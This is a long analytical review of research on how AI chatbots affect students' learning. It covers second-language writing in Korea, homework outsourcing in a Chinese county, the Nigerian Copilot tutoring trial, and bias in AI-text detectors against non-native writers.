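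Myung, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Scaffolding Breaks*, found a similar split with a chatbot designed to prevent pupils from outsourcing their writing. They worked with a teacher at a South Korean middle school, where pupils used the chatbot in class to write paragraphs of about 100 words. It gave hints and asked questions instead of supplying answers, and pupils could write to it in Korean, English or a mixture. Two to three weeks after each writing task, they wrote on the same topic without help. Of the 157 pupils who used the chatbot, 133 agreed to share their data.

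Over 80% of the sentences pupils built with the chatbot in class were grammatically correct, and low performers did as well as the others. But when tested without it, high performers correctly reused 66% of those sentences, middle performers 38% and low performers 14%.

Those figures exaggerate the effect of proficiency, because Myung and colleagues grouped pupils by their scores on that same test. A pupil who forgot her sentences got a low score and so counted as a low performer. The study also had no class without the chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped or hurt the weaker pupils' recall compared with ordinary lessons.

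The chat logs are better evidence that pupils used the tool differently, although the detailed analysis covers only 15 of them, five from each group. High performers often asked for a single word or checked whether a phrase was right, and wrote the sentence themselves. Low performers more often asked for part or all of a sentence. They also struggled with the hints. Middle and low performers expressed confusion or annoyance about 12 times per writing session, compared with about four for high performers, and some kept replying "I don't know".

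This complicates the usual advice that a teaching chatbot should withhold the answer. Park and Ryoo worry that ordinary chatbots may let learners skip the hard parts of writing. But a pupil who can't follow a hint doesn't practise those parts either, and she runs out of time in a 45-minute lesson. Myung and colleagues recommend adjusting the help to the pupil's level, which for a beginner may mean giving the sentence and explaining it. The chatbot also made mistakes that affected weaker pupils most. Korean sentences often leave out the subject, and when pupils did the same in a sentence mixing Korean and English, the chatbot sometimes misinterpreted their meaning and led them to an incorrect sentence.

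Stronger learners do not always benefit more, however. In Dae-Min Kang's study, the lowest group improved most in sentence structure and the advanced group most in vocabulary, while the group between them benefited least. Even the lowest group was at low-intermediate level, well above the Korean pupils. *Sustainable L2 writing pedagogy in Turkish higher education* compared ChatGPT's feedback with an older kind of automated feedback that focuses on grammar and other formal errors. Advanced students progressed more than intermediate ones with the older kind, but intermediate students progressed more with ChatGPT, which also helped them with ideas and organisation. Perhaps learners need a certain level of English to learn from a correction, and that level is lower when the tool explains more.

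For true beginners, a handful of studies with weak comparisons suggest that the tools greatly improve what pupils write but add little to what they remember. If that is correct, a class can look more equal than it is. The teacher who worked with Myung and colleagues said that the gap between her top and bottom pupils had been very wide, and that with the chatbot more of them finished at an intermediate level. She also found it harder to see who was struggling. She used to stop the lesson to explain a point when several pupils asked about it, but pupils now took many of those questions to the chatbot. Four or five pupils in a class of 26 took up most of her attention, and the quiet ones, who had seldom asked her questions, asked even fewer.

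## AI and homework in a Chinese county

Most of the classroom studies lasted a few weeks or a term, and a teacher or researcher usually decided how learners would use the tool, whereas pupils decide for themselves at home. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils for up to 30 months, during which most of them began using AI on their own.

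The pupils attended nine schools in one county in central China. The county has over a million people and a GDP per head of just under $6,000. Classes have 50 to 60 pupils. English is a core subject alongside Chinese and mathematics, and it counts in the exams that decide which high school and college a pupil can enter.

### Better homework, worse exams

The local education bureau supplied scores for weekly homework and for monthly closed-book exams in up to nine subjects. Pupils opened and submitted their homework on a digital platform, which recorded the time in between. In June 2025 the bureau also asked them whether they used AI and when they had started. Hardly any had used it in September 2022, when the data begin, but about 80% were using it by the time they were asked. Two-thirds used it for mathematics and 55% for English.

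Strömberg and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare pupils who took up AI with pupils who never did. Before the first group started using AI, the two groups had almost the same scores, and those scores had moved in parallel.

Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. But their exam scores were 20% lower. Both percentages are relative to the average score of pupils not using AI.

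Exam scores fell by 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Pupils' scores therefore fell more in their second language than in their first. They speak and read Chinese all day, so they still practise it when AI does their homework, but most of their English practice probably comes from school. They also used AI less for Chinese than for English, but that can't fully explain the gap, because they used it just as little for the social sciences, where scores fell most.

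### What the pupils stopped doing

Pupils who did not use AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, and those who took longer did better in both homework and exams. More than half of the AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. Their homework scores were about as high as a chatbot would get on similar questions, but their exam scores were very low. Strömberg and colleagues interpret this as pupils outsourcing their homework to AI. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes and 50% in under 45.

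The remaining users, who took 50 to 65 minutes, did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Their higher homework scores suggest they did use AI for homework. They had been average pupils before, so they weren't simply the most able.

Pupils saved only two to three hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their study time, but skipping that homework could still cut exam scores by a fifth. Homework gives pupils practice in recalling what they have learned, and a pupil who skips it may also follow less of the next lesson. If a chatbot writes her English sentences on Saturday, she may not recognise the same words in Monday's text. Pupils have probably also begun using chatbots for smaller tasks during the week, which the platform's times don't include.

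Some readers have concluded that AI is harmless for pupils who use it well. Riley (2026), in *the 50 percent problem*, objects that very few pupils kept up long hours. Strömberg told him that after five months of AI use, only four pupils ever spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment. The group that took 50 to 65 minutes was much larger, at about a fifth of established users, but even they learned no more than non-users did. (Riley's title overstates the problem, however. Half of established AI users outsourced their homework fully, not half of all pupils.)

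Homework also became a misleading signal for teachers and parents. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores tended to do worse in exams. Teachers could easily miss the decline in exam scores because each usually sees a pupil's results in only one subject, where a fall of this size is not very unusual. Parents saw every subject, but the exam scores fell gradually over six months while the homework looked excellent.

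### How large the loss was

A fall of 20% in the average exam score equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD). For comparison, Riley puts American pupils' losses after the pandemic at about 0.25 SD in mathematics. The figure is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged across subjects. A pupil who has a bad month in physics may have a good one in history, so average scores vary less than scores in any one subject, and the same fall counts as more standard deviations. Dividing each fall by the spread of scores gives these results:

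| Exam | Fall, % of the average score | Spread (SD), % of the average score | Fall in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all subjects | 20 | 14.7 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics | 22 | 26.2 | 0.84 |
| English | 17 | 24.6 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 9 | 20.6 | 0.44 |

The loss in English was therefore about 0.7 SD, half the headline figure but still very large.

The effect of averaging is itself surprisingly strong. If every subject has the same spread *s*, and scores in any two subjects have a correlation of *r*, the spread of the average over *k* subjects is

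*s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*)

With eight subjects, averaging halves the spread only if *r* is about 0.14. That is low, since pupils good at physics are usually good at mathematics too. This may be partly because teachers wrote the monthly exams themselves, so the difficulty varied by month and subject.

Henkel (2026) notes in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* that the paper gives little insight into the quality of these exams. However, Strömberg and colleagues found a similar fall (23%) in exams that used the same questions across the county, so teachers' choice of questions can't explain the result.

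Something else may have both lowered pupils' scores and led them to use AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave the county to find work. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who were not using AI saw their scores fall by more than 20% over six months. Such events are therefore very unlikely to explain most of the loss, though they could explain some of it. The figure is also a little strange, because among thousands of teenagers one would expect illness and family trouble to cause more than five falls of that size.

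The starting dates are self-reported, although teachers told pupils to check when they had registered with each AI tool. Pupils' scores did not begin to fall before the reported dates, as they would have if those dates were too late. If the dates were too early, the loss would appear to build up more slowly than it did. Any pupils who hid their AI use would be in the comparison group, which would make the loss look smaller.

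The earliest dates are the hardest to believe, because some pupils said they had started using AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November and before the Chinese chatbots that most of them used. Older language models existed, but few teenagers in the county can have used them for homework. Yet by early 2023, these pupils had apparently lost about 25% in exams. Either many of them gave the wrong date or something besides chatbots lowered their scores.

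This matters most for the entrance exams. On average, AI users scored about 7% lower than expected in both the high-school and the college entrance exam. Strömberg and colleagues emphasise much larger losses, of 24% and 18% respectively, but these apply only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years. Their explanation is that the exams cover several years of material, so pupils who started recently had learned most of it without AI. That is plausible, but the two-year group includes the pupils with the doubtful dates. The design is also weaker here because pupils take each entrance exam only once. The researchers had to use an ordinary monthly exam as the "before" score and could not check whether the two groups' scores had previously followed parallel trends.

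The estimated loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues think pupils or teachers may have adapted. The trend may not have continued, since companies now market students AI agents that can complete whole assignments. The evidence that unsupervised AI use harmed learning in this county is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the harm's size.

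### Unequal losses

Better-off pupils were more likely to use AI, but use did not keep rising with income. It was 11 percentage points more common among pupils with family incomes of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month than among those whose families reported under 200 yuan (about $28). For those above 30,000 yuan, the difference from the lowest group was 7 points. These income figures are doubtful, because half of the families reported living on less than 500 yuan a month. Pupils whose parents did knowledge-intensive work were 4 points more likely to use AI than others.

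About a third of both users and non-users had rural household registration. Strömberg and colleagues do not break down the exam losses by income or by rural and urban pupils, so the study can't show whether poorer pupils lost more. It also leaves out a tenth of the county's secondary pupils, who live mainly in remote rural areas.

The losses do differ between other groups:

| Larger fall in monthly exams | Smaller fall in monthly exams |
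|---|---|
| Top third of pupils before AI: 24% | Bottom third: 16% |
| Grades 7 to 9: 24% | Grades 10 to 12: 17% |
| Boys: 21.6% | Girls: 18.4% |
| Five or more hours of AI a week: 30% | Up to one hour: 5% |

AI use lowered strong pupils' scores more than weak pupils' scores, which narrowed the gap between them. For example, if two pupils would have scored 120 and 80 without AI but scored 96 and 64 after using it for six months, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 32. The gap narrowed because both groups learned less, so this is hardly a gain for equality.

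The gap between these pupils and native English speakers has probably widened. Tuan gets most of his English from lessons and homework, while Claire would hear and read English all day even if a chatbot wrote every essay for her. The smaller loss in Chinese suggests that outsourcing homework does less damage to a first language. But nobody has tested this by following learners and native speakers together. Strömberg and colleagues also do not report whether the strongest pupils lost most in English as well.

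Tuan can't use the tool in some situations, including the entrance exams. These exams rank candidates against each other, so pupils who outsource their homework lose places to those who do their own, and they may not find out until it is too late to catch up.

### Three experiments

Pupils in the Chinese study chose whether to use AI, whereas researchers assigned access at random in the experiments that follow. None of these experiments tested second-language learning, but each measured what people could do afterwards without AI.

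Bastani and colleagues had about a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practise mathematics and then take an exam without help. One group practised with GPT-4 as a plain chatbot that would give them the answers. A second group used the same model with guardrails, which made it give teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. A third group had no AI. According to the summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the guarded version scored 127% higher in practice, with no detectable loss in the exam. The guardrails seem to have prevented the harm, but these pupils did no better in the exam than those without AI.

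Strömberg and colleagues point out that the 17% loss in the Turkish study is close to their own 22% in mathematics. However, the Turkish loss was 0.19 SD, compared with 0.84 SD in China, so the two results are similar only as percentages. The Turkish loss appeared within a 90-minute session, while the Chinese loss took months to develop. This is probably partly because the Turkish chatbot came with the questions already loaded, so pupils did not have to learn how to get answers from it.

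Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI also makes people give up sooner. They asked American adults to solve fraction problems, gave a randomly chosen group an assistant based on GPT-5, and removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%. The group that never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

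That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass this filter with the assistant's help. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap narrowed to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. At least for fractions, then, the evidence that AI reduced performance is stronger than the evidence that it reduced persistence. The paper reports both effects across all its experiments, which included reading comprehension. But participants lost nothing by skipping or answering wrongly, unlike pupils in an entrance exam.

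The third experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, the group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD) and wrote better essays without AI, though both later results are significant only at the 10% level.

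Students with AI broke the rules more often during the first test, which may account for around a fifth of the immediate gain. Nobody broke them a week later. Other experiments also tend to find gains. Across 14 studies that tested learners without AI afterwards, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD. (Much larger claims deserve suspicion. A journal has retracted a meta-analysis that reported a gain of 0.867 SD, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).)

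In the July 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that students with better grades and admission test scores tended to gain more, and that AI access might therefore widen learning gaps. The introduction to the October version no longer mentions this. In China, the strongest pupils lost the most. One possible explanation for both patterns is that strong students benefit more from good explanations but also lose more when they stop doing their own work, though neither study tested this.

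### Explanations or finished answers

The results may differ because learners ask AI for different things. Contractor and Reyes read the students' ChatGPT logs and grouped users by whether they had asked it to explain things, write for them, or both. The table compares each group with students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| What students used ChatGPT for | Share of users | Essay written with ChatGPT | Unaided test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
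|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 61% | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Writing | 9% | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the writing submitted by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage was gone. This resembles the pattern in China, where students with the best homework often did poorly on exams. But the writing group contained only about six students, and most of the differences a week later could be due to chance. Students who used ChatGPT for both writing and explanations did at least as well afterwards as those who only asked for explanations, so having it write part of an essay did no obvious harm.

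Liu and colleagues found something similar in their second experiment. Participants who mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI.

These participants chose whether to ask for hints or answers, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning. In the same experiment, participants who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. An assistant they didn't use can't have taught them anything, so they must have been more able or more motivated, even though the groups had performed similarly on the test beforehand. The Chinese pupils who kept up their homework hours may have differed in the same way.

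Experiments that randomise how learners are steered give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes list six in which everyone used the same AI tool, but some learners got a version or instructions that encouraged them to do more of the thinking. Later test scores improved in four of them. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, pupils with the guarded tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those with the plain one. In another trial, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise. Asking for finished answers may therefore be partly a sign that a student isn't trying to learn. If so, changing the request alone won't help much.

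The amount of time students spent also matters. The American students spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI, probably because they had little else to do in the laboratory. Those with ChatGPT spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. The Chinese pupils could close the app as soon as they finished their homework, and most did. So Contractor and Reyes warn against taking their result to mean that widespread AI use will raise learning overall. Before chatbots, even students who cared only about grades had to learn something to get good ones.

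Free or cheap AI tutoring tools already exist in China, but most of the pupils preferred general chatbots that gave quick answers. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that parents and teachers check how long pupils spend on homework instead of how well they score, and that schools give more weight to closed-book exams. Spending longer on homework would help pupils who outsource it to a chatbot because nobody is watching, but it might do little for those who don't know how to learn with one, like the beginners in the language classes who asked for whole sentences. Those pupils would also need someone to show them how, as teachers did in a supervised tutoring programme in Nigeria.

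## An English tutoring programme in Nigeria

English is Nigeria's official language and the main language of its secondary schools. Pupils take exams in subjects such as physics in English, so weak English can lower their marks in almost every subject. Universities also generally require a good pass in English for any degree. But most Nigerians speak another language at home. In Benin City, in the south, this is often Edo or Nigerian Pidgin, whose grammar differs a good deal from that of the English used in exams.

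In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in nine public schools in Benin City to test whether a chatbot could help pupils learn English. They do not report which languages the pupils spoke at home. Given where they live, most were probably learning English as a second language, but some will have grown up speaking it.

### How the sessions worked

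The researchers invited everyone in the first year of senior secondary school, when pupils are typically 15, and 52% were interested. They drew lots to offer 657 of these volunteers a place, and the other 671 formed a control group that had only ordinary lessons.

The programme had twelve 90-minute sessions after school, two a week, in June and July 2024. About 30 pupils at a time worked in pairs in a computer lab, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. The topics, such as synonyms or argumentative essays, followed each week's English syllabus.

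A teacher supervised each session but did not teach a lesson. The teacher supplied the opening prompt, walked around the room, suggested other prompts when a pair got stuck, and warned pupils that the chatbot could invent things. The teachers had three days of training, in which they acted out a session. Some normally taught chemistry or mathematics, according to the research team's talk, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (World Bank, 2025).

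The prompt turned a general chatbot into a tutor. In the example that the team read out, the pupil gives her school year and city, names a topic, and asks Copilot to act as an experienced English grammar tutor. The prompt then sets out a routine:

1. Copilot explains the point and checks that the pupil has understood.
2. It sets a question or exercise and waits for an answer.
3. If the answer is right, it praises the pupil and continues. If it is wrong, it offers encouragement and a hint.
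4. If the second attempt is also wrong, it may give the answer with an explanation before moving on.

The last step matters for beginners, because some of the Korean pupils whose chatbot withheld answers got stuck. In Benin City, a pupil could get the answer after two attempts, so it corrected a mistake she had already made. But the routine was only an instruction, and pupils could type whatever they liked afterwards. De Simone and colleagues left studying the conversations to future research, so it isn't clear how closely Copilot or the pupils followed the routine.

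Many pupils had never used a computer, and they spent part of the first weeks setting up email and Copilot accounts, according to the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria*. Power and internet cuts interrupted sessions, and floods kept some pupils away. On average, those with a place attended 72% of the sessions, or about 13 hours.

### What the pupils learned

At the end, both groups took a multiple-choice test on paper, so the results measure how pupils performed without help. The first column of figures shows the effect of being offered a place, including for pupils who rarely came. The second adjusts for pupils who missed the final test.

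| Outcome | Effect (SD) | Effect adjusted for missing pupils (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| English | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| The schools' own English exam | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The English result (0.23 in the paper's abstract) is more relevant here than the headline result of 0.31 for the whole test. The whole test included questions about AI and computers, which the control group had not studied in the sessions. The questions were multiple choice, so they didn't measure whether pupils also wrote better English.

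The result on the schools' own exam is reassuring because the researchers did not design the exam and it covered more than the six weeks of the programme. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* suggests that pupils may have used their new AI skills to study other topics independently, but they had little time to do so, since the exam was on 12 July, the day after the last session. Neither test shows whether the gains lasted, and the Korean beginners who learned from Google Translate had lost most of their gains within a month.

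The trial's main weakness is that many pupils missed the final test. About 64% of those offered a place took the test, compared with 50% of the control group. The comparison is biased if the two groups lost different kinds of pupil. The adjusted figures reduce this problem by giving more weight to pupils who resemble the missing ones in school, sex and earlier exam results. De Simone and colleagues describe the results as largely unchanged by the adjustment, but the effect on the school exam falls by about a third.

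They also calculate a worst and a best case by removing the surplus test-takers from the programme group, assuming first that they were its highest scorers and then its lowest. For English, the published range is 0.20 to 0.24 SD, which looks much too narrow. Reducing 64% to 50% removes over a fifth of the programme group's test-takers. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top or bottom fifth moves the average by nearly 0.4 SD. The range should then be roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so in the worst case there was no gain. That case is unlikely, but the adjusted estimate of 0.19 seems a safer guide than 0.24.

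World Bank analysts re-ran and verified the calculations, according to the *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). This is good evidence against arithmetic errors, but it doesn't show whether the method properly accounted for the missing pupils.

The result also depends heavily on the largest school. Without it, the effect on the whole test drops from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and is no reason to expect it to halve. Pupils at that school may have gained several times as much as the others, either by chance or because the programme ran better there.

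### Chatbot, teachers or extra time

The control group had no extra lessons. Besides the chatbot, pupils in the programme had about 13 more hours of English, a trained adult in the room and a classmate to work with. The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

They still believe that the chatbot played a central role, because human tutoring usually achieves little unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, and here one teacher supervised about 30 pupils. This is reasonable, especially where the supervisor was a chemistry teacher. But pupils who spent 13 hours on textbook exercises would probably also have done better on a test of the same topics. A third group doing those exercises, or having lessons with a teacher, would have shown how much the chatbot added.

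Computer tutoring can also work without an LLM. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used older software to adjust exercises to each pupil's level. The programme improved Hindi scores by 0.23 SD in four and a half months. The Nigerian programme achieved a similar gain in less time, and a free chatbot doesn't need the large bank of graded questions that such software relies on.

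The trial's results may understate the benefit, because teachers let some control pupils into the sessions, particularly in the early weeks, and pupils in the two groups could share what they had learned at school.

Other features of the trial make its results harder to generalise. Everyone in it had volunteered to stay after school. The volunteers were not clearly better students, since they had done slightly better than their classmates in one earlier exam and slightly worse in the next, but pupils who have to be made to attend may learn less. The schools also had space for a computer lab, which is unusual there, although many lacked computers and the World Bank donated more than 200 old ones.

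In March 2026, De Simone and Tiberti revisited the same six-week trial in *How AI tutors improved learning in Nigeria*. The closest new comparison is a mathematics trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Researchers randomly chose half of 48 classes in grades 7 and 8 to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which asks pupils questions and rarely gives solutions. These classes used it in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, with pupils again working in pairs and a teacher leading.

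These sessions replaced ordinary lessons, so the pupils had no extra teaching time. Teachers in both groups had received the same training. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49. A programme like this can therefore work without added hours, at least in mathematics.

Google has an interest in the result, although it hired an outside company to write and run the tests. Contractor and Reyes report that the analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 pupils enrolled. The trial also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of how teachers organised the lessons around it.

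### From six weeks to "two years"

The World Bank has described the Nigerian gains as nearly two years of typical learning in six weeks. To get this figure, the researchers divided the effect by the amount that pupils normally gain in a school year. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* traces the measure to a World Bank estimate that a school year in low- and middle-income countries raises literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 SD. De Simone and colleagues' results imply a figure of about 0.16:

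- English: 0.24 / 0.16 = 1.5 years
- Whole test: 0.31 / 0.16 = about 2 years

The result varies a lot with the inputs. Dividing the adjusted English effect (0.19) by the top of the World Bank's range (0.21) gives about 0.9 years. Using the adjusted effect on the school exam instead gives 0.6 to 0.9 years.

Even if the calculation is correct, the "two years" describe the size of a difference in test scores, not how much English the pupils covered. The test covered the syllabus for those six weeks, and a large difference is easier to produce on a few recently taught topics than across a whole language. A pupil can be far ahead of her classmates on synonyms and argumentative essays without knowing anything from next year's course.

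The programme cost about $48 per pupil, including materials, training and payments to teachers, but not electricity or school buildings. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the benefits were worth 161 to 260 times the cost. Based on data from Kenya on how learning affects pay, they assume that the English gain will raise each pupil's wages by 14% throughout a 40-year career. If pupils forget most of what they learned within a year, most of that benefit disappears.

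The projection for a full school year is weaker still. De Simone and colleagues estimate that each session attended added 0.031 SD to the whole-test score. A student who attended two sessions a week for 36 weeks would gain 72 × 0.031, or 2.23 SD. At the trial's attendance rate, they predict 1.55 SD, or about ten years of schooling by their conversion. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* reports that researchers trying to replicate a famous result on one-to-one human tutoring find an average gain of about 0.5 SD. The predicted gain is about three times that, for teenagers sharing a chatbot in pairs.

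The projection assumes that gains continue at the same rate. Pupils who attended more sessions learned more, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. But the programme had only twelve sessions, and the researchers did not randomly assign how many each pupil attended, so keener pupils may have both attended more and learned more. A longer programme might well produce larger gains, but these data can't show how much larger.

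Even the adjusted English gain of 0.19 SD would be a good result for $48, since the median effect on reading in randomised trials in low- and middle-income countries is 0.14 SD. The World Bank's claim that the programme outperformed 80% of such trials refers to the whole test. For language alone, the figure is closer to 70%.

### Who gained most

Pupils with better earlier exam results gained more from the programme. On the whole test, the estimated effect is

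0.31 + 0.15 × earlier exam score

where the earlier score is in standard deviations above or below the average. A pupil one standard deviation above average gained 0.46 SD, while one who was one standard deviation below gained 0.16. At two standard deviations below average, the formula predicts almost no gain.

Weaker pupils also attended a little less often. The researchers suggested this might explain part of the difference in gains, but it can explain very little. Pupils with exam scores one standard deviation (SD) higher attended about 0.4 more sessions, worth roughly 0.01 SD at the researchers' estimated gain per session, whereas the difference in gains was 0.15 SD.

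Better-off pupils benefited more too. The effect rose by 0.11 SD for each point on an index of household goods, internet access, study space and parents' education. De Simone and colleagues point out that many poorer pupils were using a computer for almost the first time, so they had to learn how it worked before they could use it to learn English.

Girls gained about 0.38 SD, while the estimate for boys was slightly below zero. The World Bank's statement that the programme benefited all students is therefore less clearly true for boys. The estimate for boys is imprecise because they made up only about a fifth of the pupils. The researchers also warn that a girls-only school with weak earlier results seems to have influenced the comparison. In the talk, María Barrón, who designed the prompts, wondered whether girls felt less embarrassed asking a chatbot questions than asking a teacher, but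 the team had not interviewed pupils about this.

The advantage for stronger pupils appeared in Sierra Leone as well, where the effect was 0.20 SD larger for each standard deviation of earlier mathematics skill. A programme like this could therefore narrow the gap between countries while widening the gap inside a school. Suppose Isoken and Efe attend the same school in Benin City, where Isoken is one standard deviation above the average in English and Efe one below. Claire, the native speaker, is three above it. If the two pupils' English improves according to the formula and Claire's stays the same, the gaps change as follows:

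| Gap between | Before (SD) | After (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Claire and Isoken | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| Claire and Efe | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Isoken and Efe | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Both Nigerian pupils get closer to Claire, but only if she does not get a good AI tutor herself. Efe also falls further behind Isoken, which hurts Efe if they compete for the same university place.

De Simone and colleagues recommend teaching digital skills earlier, which would help Efe if she spent most of each session looking for the right keys. Google suspects that weak reading was another barrier in Sierra Leone. If Efe can't follow Copilot's explanations, she may need them in simpler English or in the language she speaks at home.

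## AI detectors and students writing in a second language

A lecturer marking an essay written at home sees only the finished text, and many universities have turned to software that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote it. Sometimes the software labels human writing as AI, an error known as a false positive. If this happens more often to students writing in a second language, the software adds to the disadvantages they already face when working in English.

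### How a detector scores a text

An LLM writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it, and usually picking a likely one. A detector can apply the same estimates to a finished essay. It goes through the text word by word and records the probability that the model gave to the word the student actually used. The usual summary is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *P*)

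where *P* is the probability of each word. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the writer had picked each word from 20 equally likely ones. Low perplexity means predictable text, which is what chatbots tend to produce.

People with a limited vocabulary also write predictably, so an AI detector may mistake their work for a chatbot's. Suppose Tuan, who is writing in his second language, calls an experiment "very important" because those are the words he knows. A chatbot might use the same words because they are the most likely ones. If Claire, a native speaker, calls it "a bit of a faff", the detector is less likely to flag her work, although both students did their own writing.

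Misspelt or wrongly inflected words, by contrast, make writing less predictable. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable than those by native pupils, probably because Czech has so many word endings to get wrong. A student who writes simple, correct English may therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged than one who makes many mistakes.

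Developers build other detectors by training a model to tell essays by people from essays by LLMs. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, warns that such detectors become less reliable when the texts differ from the training examples. They may therefore be less reliable on second-language writing if the training examples didn't include any.

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an essay counts as AI-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer students but misses more AI text.

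### Seven detectors in 2023

The best-known evidence of bias dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

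Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary in the American pupils' essays, the share flagged rose to 57%. This is good evidence that plain wording caused much of the problem. It also shows how poor these detectors were, since they passed most of the TOEFL essays only after ChatGPT had edited them, and a student could have avoided a false accusation by using ChatGPT.

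However, the sample was small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups also differed in age and had been given different tasks. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) criticises detector research for looking for unfairness only in characteristics of the writer, such as language status. An essay written in a timed exam may be plainer than one written without time pressure, whoever the writer is.

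### Later tests

Al Ali and colleagues ran the same English essays through a newer commercial detector, Plagramme. It wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. In 2023, even the best of the seven detectors had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Predictable wording no longer explained the remaining gap, because Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to perplexity. In Czech, neither Plagramme nor two detectors the researchers built showed a consistent bias against non-native speakers.

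The most reassuring result comes from real applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the essays of 7,462 applicants through GPTZero, another commercial detector, and counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero classified it that way with high confidence. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three application rounds before ChatGPT could have played much part. The researchers also did not find a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores.

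Evidence from large writing exams supports the same conclusion. Hao cites studies he co-wrote showing that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. He works for ETS, which runs the TOEFL, so he has an interest in the matter. But detection should work better on these exams because the questions are fixed and developers can train on large numbers of genuine answers from supervised candidates, which don't exist when a lecturer sets a new essay question.

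The results are more worrying for detectors that anyone can download. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 of them on 41,743 essays by American school pupils, a quarter of them classed as English learners. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, although the effect was usually small. Language status clearly mattered for four detectors, two of which were no better than chance at recognising AI text. The most accurate detector treated learners and other pupils almost identically. The bias fell mainly on learners who were not white. Seven detectors flagged their essays more often than the other essays, compared with one for white learners.

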